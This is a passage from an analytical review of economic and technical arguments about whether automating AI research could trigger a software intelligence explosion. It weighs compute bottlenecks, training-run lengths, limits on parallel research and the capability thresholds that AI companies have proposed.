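The assumption is a bigger problem in the second version, where the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute and so never changes in the data. Only headcount can vary, so the estimate depends entirely on how the companies' hiring changed with prices and the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The exercise did identify what would settle the question, and that is more useful than either estimate.

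### Counting compute in the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill used the middle case, σ = 1, to see how a fixed supply of chips would affect their estimates of *r*. They put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If AI labour rises by 1 per cent and compute stays fixed, research effort rises by a third of a per cent, so the effective returns are a third of *r*. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Even the top of their range for language models, 3.2, falls to just over 1.

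They also made an estimate that included compute from the start. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third produces an *r* of about 0.95 before the correction and 0.3 after it. Like the publication counts, this estimate leaves out what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

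The threefold reduction depends on the assumption that σ = 1. The reduction shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant if labour can replace compute more easily than this assumes, and threefold is too small a reduction if labour replaces compute less easily. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest. Researchers could also test whether algorithms found in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. But testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how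 much software progress comes from data.

### Replies to the objection

Sceptics at Epoch AI quantified the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. The sceptics argued that an elasticity this low would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, though they admitted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

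Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By his calculation, an elasticity of 0.7 implies that software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today, however many superintelligent researchers worked on it. Estimates of the elasticity from across the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

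Davidson gives several reasons not to carry these figures over to AI. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. He thinks AI systems doing research could reorganise in days or weeks.

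These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they don't give a better number. It is also doubtful that research could be reorganised quickly, since a new way of doing research would need testing on the same scarce chips.

Davidson argues more specifically that abundant labour can get more out of each chip. AI researchers could think longer before each experiment, design it better, stop it as soon as the outcome is clear, and optimise the code it runs on. They could also replace a large experiment with a small one, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He therefore finds a limit below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply maintain that the limit is low. The gains from optimising code, at least, are themselves limited.

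Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed both to run an AI researcher and to train a model of a given ability. On the same chips, the company can then run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution σ is. If AI research works this way, the condition for explosive growth goes back to *r* > 1.

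The sceptic can reply that the company will use the new method in its frontier model too. That model will be better, but on a fixed stock of chips it will take as much compute to train as the last one. If an informative experiment has to use a hundredth of that compute, each experiment will take as much compute as before, and efficiency gains will not let the company run more of them.

Forethought gives two reasons why computing power for experiments might not limit the speed-up. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller training runs. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. Algorithmic progress did not slow down as a result.

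The first answer is possible, but only if AI researchers keep finding ways to learn from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of the frontier size. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from small runs, and show that it doesn't change their conditions if the usable size is a fixed fraction of the frontier. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number still doesn't grow.

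The historical argument is harder to dismiss. If near-frontier experiments also became scarcer within companies, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is too low. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of the shortage. Some of the measured progress may also have come from the larger training runs.

Davidson adds that a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. It might improve the software around a finished model or have models generate better data. This weakens the case for a hard limit, though generating and checking data also takes a lot of compute.

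He concludes that σ probably lies between about 0.83 and 1, and that the difference within this range matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the difference, because a thousand times the labour would raise research effort only 10-fold at the lower end of his range, about a third of the 32-fold rise at the upper end. Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that the sceptics at Epoch AI would disagree.

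Sceptics also argue more broadly that research contributes less to growth than people suppose. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of American productivity growth to capital investment and about a tenth to private research. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. These figures suggest that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work. They are little evidence of how fast AI software could improve on a fixed supply of chips, because growth in the whole economy depends on factories, roads and machines that AI software doesn't need.

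### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Compute may also limit progress after a discovery, because some algorithms are much better than the alternatives only in large training runs. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the MIT FutureTech group, trained many small language models to compare three designs: a modern transformer, a transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The largest model had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

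The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. The savings from the refinements since 2017 were about the same at every size the researchers tested, and most were less than twofold.

They found one other improvement that depends on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. The older rule, which favoured large models and little data, does little harm in small runs but wastes more and more compute as runs grow.

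Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² operations, and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. A 2024 study by Ho and others, based on hundreds of historical language models, had estimated about 22,000-fold for the same period. In the Gundlach estimate, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better rule for 3.7 and everything else they counted for 2.6. Measured in logarithms, the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total. In a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the same eleven years of research yield about a 20-fold gain.

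This makes the usual measurements of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. If developers invented nothing new from now on and simply trained the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but not at all when measured against the previous year's transformers.

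If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, and *r* could fall substantially. Based on this research, Cunningham and colleagues put pretraining progress at 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, *r* would be about 0.8 at the first rate and about 0.4 at the second. The second figure may be too low for a company whose chip supply stopped growing at today's frontier, since its runs would still be large enough to benefit from methods that fail at small scale.

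In an extreme version of the problem, capability equals the training compute, *T*, multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more chips. Even a million AI researchers developing better algorithms couldn't raise capability beyond 10,000 without more compute.

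Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. With compute growing 4- or 5-fold a year, a method that worked well only with little compute was of little use to a leading company. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people and AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look for them.

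Small tests can also mislead researchers looking for new methods. An algorithm might look mediocre in a small test but excellent in a large one, and a company that can run only small tests would discard it. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which progress depends on near-frontier experiments. However, Gundlach and colleagues used models with under 30 million parameters to detect the growing advantage of transformers, so a series of small experiments can reveal which methods improve with scale. But they already knew that transformers had won, and an AI researcher choosing among thousands of untested ideas would not know which to look for.

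The study's figures depend on a long extrapolation, from runs of about 10¹⁶ operations or more to runs roughly a million times larger. A slight change in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably, and LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. The study doesn't test data or reinforcement learning, and it stops in 2023. Many of the gains since then have come from reinforcement learning, so the share of current progress that depends on scale is unknown.

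The supply of chips is still growing quickly. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the company has committed about $50 billion to total compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that the faster build-out needed for continued scaling would require dramatic economic changes. If growth in chips slows before AI systems can do most of the research, companies will have more AI researchers competing for computing power to run experiments, and tests of methods that help only in larger training runs will be delayed.

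## How long experiments and training runs take

More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't always bring the results sooner. Training a neural network takes a long series of small adjustments, and the chips can't calculate one until they have finished the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers worked on it, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Steps like these take time, which can hold back research even when chips and researchers are plentiful.

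### Steps that have to wait for one another

Researchers wait for an experiment to finish and study the result before designing the next one. Once they settle on a design, the final training run takes months, and the finished model still needs evaluation. Evaluation before public release need not slow the software loop, since a company's staff can use a new model before its customers do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test models before internal use, which would add some time to every round of the loop.

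Suppose a line of research needs 30 experiments in a row. Each runs for two days, and the researchers spend a day on each result, so the work takes 90 days. If they could think instantly, it would still take 60 days.

A company could use extra chips to save some of that time by running follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. If each result could lead to any of three follow-ups, the company could run all three alongside the first experiment and ignore the two it doesn't need. Two rounds would then take as long as one, but they would require four experiments instead of two. Completing five rounds at once would require 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments instead of five, so saving time this way soon becomes very expensive. Real research also has far more than three possible next steps. Trammell considers the extreme case of trying every possible model. With 10 trillion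 parameters, each either 0 or 1, just storing all the versions with today's technology would require a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

### What a fixed training run does to the pace

Suppose a model generation takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the research takes 0.3 months and the full cycle takes 3.3 months instead of 6, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if the research took no time, training would still take three months, so the cycle would be only twice as fast.

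Better algorithms can shorten the training run too. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, and the company uses the whole saving to finish sooner, the run takes 1.5 months. The cycle then takes 1.8 months, which makes it 3.3 times as fast as at the start. For the whole cycle to become ten times faster, training efficiency has to rise tenfold as well, and none of that gain can go into making the model better.

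These figures assume that the company does the same amount of research for each generation of models. It could instead keep the research phase at three months and do ten times as much research for each model, or continue research during the training run, as companies do now. In principle, progress per year could then rise as much as tenfold, even though new models arrived no more often. But the current model would have to do all that research without help from its successor. If each generation of AI agents soon runs out of improvements it can find, as the apple-picking comparison suggests, much of the extra research would achieve little.

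### How long frontier runs are

Training runs at the frontier have been getting longer. In July 2025, Epoch AI analysed 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and the rest came from more or better chips. There doesn't seem to be a more recent measurement in the debate, and Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still cite Epoch AI's analysis for their figure of three months or more.

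The trend towards longer runs can't continue for long, because a company that starts a run today commits itself to today's methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, so the same spending buys about four times as much effective computing power. If the company has to finish by a fixed date, it does best with a run that lasts 1/ln(3 × 1.35) years, or about 8.6 months. With a longer run, it would lose more by starting with worse methods and chips than it would gain from the extra training time. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

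The same formula suggests that if AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would last only about a month. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to shorten their runs as progress accelerated. However, the formula may describe their behaviour poorly. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tested an earlier version of the model. It found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose the length of a run.

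Better methods have already made small training runs much shorter. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training a small version of GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy took about 45 minutes on eight H100 chips in early 2024. By January 2025, participants in the NanoGPT competition had cut this to 3 minutes. The record then barely moved for half a year before falling to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Frontier companies have also made large efficiency gains, but they have used them to train better models rather than to finish sooner.

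### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much training runs would slow an acceleration in software progress. Davidson first supposed that, after full automation, a company could use every software improvement immediately. Under that assumption, he estimated that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

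If improvements also have to go through a training run, the company can double the overall pace only by halving the length of the run as well. That takes one more doubling of training efficiency, so the company needs six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining makes the most difference in the fastest scenarios. In a very aggressive one, the company needs two doublings instead of one.

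The calculation assumes that reducing the compute needed for training also reduces the time it takes. This is true if a new method halves the number of adjustments the model needs. But if the method halves the work in each adjustment, and the company uses the same number of chips, each chip has less to do and spends more of its time waiting for data from the others. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide the training work finely enough.

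He also built a simple simulation, which gave a less reassuring result. The simulation begins when a newly trained model can do all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the available compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the model. The table gives the number of months until simulated capability becomes infinite.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if the first run took 30 days | With retraining, if the first run took 100 days |
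|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Capability won't really become infinite, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the numbers of months. In the bottom row, software also improves more than twice as fast at the start. With a first run of 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Some of this slowdown may come from a shortage of compute rather than of time, because the version without retraining uses all its compute for research.

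The 20 per cent and threefold figures differ mainly because the first calculation assumes companies have gradually shortened their training runs as progress sped up, while in the simulation full automation arrives when a run still takes 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies had already cut training runs to a month or less, or could greatly improve models without retraining them. Since runs have been getting longer, the threefold figure is the better estimate for a sudden breakthrough. If automation is gradual, companies will have time and a commercial reason to shorten their runs first.

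### Ways around a long run

A company can avoid retraining from scratch by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by giving it better tools and instructions. These changes may take days or less, but they leave the model's basic design and most of its knowledge unchanged. Ord points out that the loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because each affects only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own supporting software might get somewhat better, but its underlying model would stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and so should go further, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far.

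Shorter runs let a company start training new models more often, but each model is less capable than it could have been. Shortening a three-month run to one month on the same chips cuts training compute by a factor of three. Algorithms currently improve 3-fold a year, so they would take a year to make up the difference. During a rapid acceleration in which algorithms improved ten times as fast, they would take only about five weeks. A company could also shorten a run by using more chips for it, which would leave fewer for experiments.

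Small tests shorten the wait for experimental results if researchers can use them to predict what will happen in a large run. They are less reliable than large tests because methods can perform differently at larger scale, and a mistake may not show until the final run is well under way. If one in five three-month runs failed this way and nobody noticed until the end, each successful model would take an average of 3.75 months of training. Companies would try to notice sooner, but they would have little early warning if a method lost its advantage only at the largest scale.

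### How far research can be divided

A company with a million AI researchers could try to save time by dividing the work among them. In the standard economic models, adding researchers always speeds up discovery. If λ, which measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to the number of researchers, is 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers makes discovery 1,000 times as fast.

Trammell finds it implausible that progress could become arbitrarily fast in this way. Two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one, so more researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. He argues that this requires "parallelization technology", meaning tools and methods for dividing and coordinating research. The technology available at any given time limits how many researchers can contribute. If it lets at most 10,000 times as many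 researchers contribute, then with the same λ, discovery becomes 100 times as fast, and any researchers beyond that limit add nothing.

The outcome after full automation then depends on how quickly AI systems can raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual condition for an explosion, *r* > 1, still applies. If it rises more slowly, but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still happens but is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right. His argument weakens the case for an explosion based on past values of *r* above 1, but it gives no new reason to expect one if *r* is below 1.

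AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model begin with the same knowledge and can exchange code and experimental records without years of training, so the ceiling may rise suddenly when they take over the research. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

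One reply to Trammell is that a company needs fewer parallel workers if each thinks faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that new insights have to come one after another, so adding agents doesn't produce them sooner. On that view, a system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could still fit a year of insights into a few days.

Faster thinking avoids the difficulty of coordinating many researchers, but not the wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 rounds, each with a day of thought and a day of computation. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts it from 200 days to 101. The AI researchers could also use their speed to think more in each round. If ten times as much thought per round halved the number of rounds, each round would take 0.1 days of thought and a day of computation, and the project would take 55 days. The reply is therefore strongest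 for mathematics and programming, where thought takes up most of the time, and weakest for training methods that only a long run can test. Trammell himself counts smarter AI researchers as a separate way to speed up progress, which the ceiling on their number doesn't prevent.

There is little evidence of where the ceiling is. The NanoGPT record came from many separate refinements, which suggests that people can divide some optimisation work well, but some refinements may have depended on earlier ones. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and observing when additional agents mostly duplicate others' work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise.

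### Delays between generations

It might seem that a long enough delay between generations would prevent acceleration from sustaining itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that it would not. His condition closely resembles the one that Cunningham and colleagues derived from elasticities:

*R* = χ*a* / σ > 1

Here *a* measures how much an increase in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. σ measures how quickly progress gets harder as capability rises. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if *R* is above 1, while the improvement's effect fades if *R* is below 1. The length of a round doesn't appear in the condition.

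The delay limits the speed of the acceleration instead. However fast the research goes, the effect of an improvement can be multiplied by *R* only once per round. If the delay is τ years, the effect can grow at a continuous rate of at most ln(*R*)/τ a year. Burtsev uses a delay of six months for illustration. With that delay and an *R* of 1.5, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. With a delay of three months, the limit is about 5-fold, and with one month, about 130-fold. If *R* is only 1.1 and the delay is six months, the limit is 21 per cent a year. A company could cross the threshold and be unable to tell the result from ordinary progress for some time.

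In practice, the causes of delay may also affect the threshold. Burtsev notes that human review and experimental capacity can become bottlenecks as the volume of research rises, which would lower χ and therefore *R*, making the feedback weaker as well as slower. Existing data aren't enough to estimate *a*, χ and σ separately, so his formula can't yet be used to tell which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

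Ord reaches a similar conclusion about speed by considering a feedback loop's generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. If that time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in finite time (a mathematical singularity), no matter how much each generation improves on the last. If each generation improves by the same percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential, though possibly much faster than today's. A minimum of one month would still allow twelve generations a year.

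Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence of how much slow processes hold back AI progress. Companies could provide such evidence by disclosing when each training run began and ended, and when they started using the resulting model to help develop its successor.

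## Which levels of AI research ability would matter

Chips and waiting times limit what AI researchers could achieve, but the speed-up also depends on which parts of the research AI systems can take over. Companies and research groups have proposed several thresholds of ability. Their names sound alike, but they differ in which tasks they cover, whether people still take part and whether cost matters.

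### The proposed thresholds

The least demanding level is OpenAI's "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached this level in September 2026. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which would carry out larger research projects on its own. OpenAI will use its own judgement to decide how large a project has to be.

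The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates programming from the rest of AI research. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company, while people still decided which experiments to run. A "superhuman AI researcher" could do the job of the best human AI researcher, only faster, and would be cheap enough for the company to run many copies.

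Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his threshold on what the system produces. In May 2026 he predicted an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the prediction as a model "fully training its successor". That is a weaker condition, because a system could train a successor from an existing recipe without designing anything. The essay that Clark and Marina Favaro wrote for Anthropic a month after his prediction requires the system to design its successor too.

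Forethought sets the threshold at a system that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. This covers every job a person can do from a computer, including those that contribute only indirectly to the next model, but not physical work such as installing chips.

Cunningham and colleagues add a condition on cost. They call AI research "automatable" when AI systems can, on their own, make improvements that at least match those of human researchers for the same money. They point out that automatable research might not be automated, because a company is slow to reorganise or because regulators insist that it keep its researchers.

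Anthropic also uses a threshold based on the pace of progress instead of what a system can do, which is met if the pace has doubled and stayed doubled. In September 2026, Anthropic found that this had not happened, as the earlier estimates would suggest. Under the cube-root rule, a fourfold gain in output per person adds 59 per cent to research effort. By the same rule, each person would have to produce about 38 times as much to double overall progress if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and about 19 times as much if they improve 10-fold. The rule is unreliable for such large changes, but a fourfold gain is clearly far too small to double progress.

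The table puts the thresholds roughly in order of difficulty, except for the last, which doesn't belong on the same scale.

| Threshold | What AI systems must do | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks lasting a few days | Who could choose the problems if people didn't |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | All the coding | Choosing and interpreting experiments |
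| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Larger projects, unaided | How large the projects must be |
| Builder of its successor (Clark) | Everything needed for the next model | How much better the next model must be, and how long it may take |
| Replacement for any remote research worker (Forethought) | Every job done from a computer | What it may cost |
| Equal to people at equal cost (Cunningham and colleagues) | Improvements as good as people's, for the same money | How fast it works |
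| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | The best researcher's job, faster and in many copies | How much faster, and how many copies |
| Doubled pace (Anthropic) | Whatever it takes to double the pace | Which tasks AI does |

### What "matches top human researchers" can mean

Forecasters often ask when AI will match top human researchers, but two people could use that standard and mean systems with very different effects.

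The result of the comparison depends first on which tasks it covers. Anthropic says that its new staff get specific tasks, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they get goals, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out the method themselves. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next. Anthropic says that Claude can now often find the method but is much weaker at choosing the goal. If the comparison covered only the first two kinds of work, the AI could come out ahead even though the senior staff were still indispensable.

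Reliability matters as well. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, and each failure were independent, Claude would get through all five only about a quarter of the time. Because nobody knows in advance where the failures will occur, someone has to check everything to find them.

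The next choice is between the level of the median researcher and that of the best. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that in the standard economic models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would therefore do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible. If he is right, a million copies of a median researcher might never make some discoveries that one exceptional person would.

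Speed, cost and the number of copies are harder to separate, because a company can trade one for another. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Chan and colleagues estimated in 2026 that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

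The condition about running costs matters a lot. Models already do better when they think for longer, so the first system to match an expert may do so by thinking for a very long time. Forethought considers a system that needs thousands of seconds of thought to equal one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of that system would do the work of only a few thousand people, which is too little to transform the pace of research even if each copy matched the ability of a top human researcher.

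### Systems that would pass some tests and fail others

An AI system might do everything the best human researcher can do but cost ten times as much to run. It could replace any remote worker and build its own successor, so it would pass Forethought's test and Clark's. It would fail the equal-cost test and be too expensive to count as a superhuman AI researcher. A company would save it for problems that its best people had no time for.

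The high cost might not last. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to run a model of given ability halved about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about 20 months, and a thousandfold one in about five years. AI help would shorten both periods. Even so, a company could announce that AI had matched its best researcher and then see little change in the pace of its research for a year or more.

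A second system runs experiments very well but chooses them badly. It could be an excellent automated coder and research intern but couldn't replace the people who decide what to test. Suppose one in ten of the experiments people choose teaches them something useful, compared with one in fifty of those the AI chooses. The AI then has to run five times as many to learn as much. If the company had plenty of spare chips, it might accept that. If its supply of chips were fixed, it would do better to let people choose the experiments and have the AI do the rest. It's unclear whether this system would pass Clark's test, because it might well build a successor alone, but only a slightly better one and at great expense.

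A system that produced all of a company's training data and did nothing else would fail every test that refers to a researcher's job, including the one for coders. Yet if better data has driven most past progress, as Millidge argues, and if the system could keep improving the data from one model to the next, it might speed up progress more than an automated coder would. Only Anthropic's test would register the change, because it counts a doubling in the pace of progress whatever its cause. But a test of pace gives no warning, because a company can be sure that progress has doubled for good only after the faster progress has happened.

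### Why the last tasks matter

If people need 100 hours for a research project and AI takes over 95 of them, the remaining 5 hours set a limit. Even if the AI finishes its part instantly, the project can go at most 20 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the results for several shares and speeds.

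| Speed of AI on its share of the work | 80% of the work | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast as people | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 91 | 1,000 |
| Instantaneous | 5 | 20 | 100 | no limit |

If AI does 80 per cent of the research, making it 1,000 times as fast as people instead of 100 times hardly speeds up the research overall, because people still do the slow part. At 99 per cent, the same increase matters a good deal. These shares are measured by the time the work used to take people, so writing 80 per cent of the code doesn't count as doing 80 per cent of the research unless research consists entirely of coding.

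The economist Charles Jones, whose model of innovation underlies the test for self-sustaining acceleration, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. Large improvements in some tasks add little to output while other essential tasks improve slowly. In AI research, the weak links might be choosing research directions, checking results, or debugging training runs that fail for no obvious reason.

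The human share may also grow as AI does more. If 2 of the 5 hours left to people are spent checking, and the AI's work needs three times as much checking as a colleague's would, people will need 9 hours and the limit will fall from 20 to 11. AI systems can take over some of the checking, as Claude has with code at Anthropic, but that helps only if people trust the reviewer.

But the limits in the table's bottom row are too low if more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. For example, a company short of good judgement could have AI run ten small tests instead of asking its best researcher to pick one. Tadepalli's model allows for this, and his value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks raises the limit from 5 to about 62 at 80 per cent automation, and from 20 to about 2,200 at 95 per cent. A company would need unlimited AI labour to reach those limits.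 If its AI systems supplied 100 times as much labour as its staff, his formula gives a 32-fold gain in research capacity at 80 per cent automation and a 91-fold gain at 95 per cent.

The difference between a 5-fold and a 32-fold gain comes entirely from an assumption about how well tasks can replace one another. Chan and colleagues say we lack empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how strongly they will hold back the rest. Running ten tests instead of one also takes ten times the chips, but Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run the AI researchers, not the compute used for their tests. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore probably faces limits closer to the strict ones than his figures imply.

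### Whether automation can outrun its bottlenecks

The limit set by tasks that need people rises as AI takes over more of them. If their share of the work falls from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the strict limit on the speed-up rises from 20 times to 40, and another halving raises it to 80. Progress can keep accelerating if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but if the share stops falling at 1 per cent, the limit stays at 100.

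*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models innovation as a network in which advances in one field speed up research in others. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, report its finding that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even though some tasks remain bottlenecks along the way. Tasks that still need humans therefore don't rule out an explosion, but the result doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. It also involves hardware, and factories and data centres take years to build.

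Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts in which AI can improve only one of two processes needed for training. These spurts fade because the improved process uses a shrinking share of the compute. If each process starts out using half of the compute, a 1 per cent improvement in the one that AI works on raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After a tenfold improvement, that process uses only an eleventh of the compute, so another 1 per cent adds just 0.09 per cent. The feedback is then less than a fifth as strong, even though the AI is as good at its part of the work as before. A company could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration one year and fail to meet it the next. The spurt resumes if AI learns to improve the other process.

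Tadepalli gives two conditions for a software-driven explosion with a fixed number of people and chips. First, each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. With his elasticity of 0.61, each doubling has to eliminate about 24 per cent of the remaining human tasks. Second, each doubling of research must at least double the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply. A company that meets only the first condition has to spread its AI labour ever more thinly over more tasks, while one that meets only the second has plenty of AI labour but is held back by the tasks that only people can do.

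His central estimates are 3.45 for ability and 1.07 for cost, where anything above 1 passes. Both 95 per cent intervals extend below 1, from 0.60 to 8.22 for ability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for cost. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, and cost was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. This suggests that the usual thresholds emphasise the wrong thing, since most concern what AI systems can do and few cover how much of it a company can afford.

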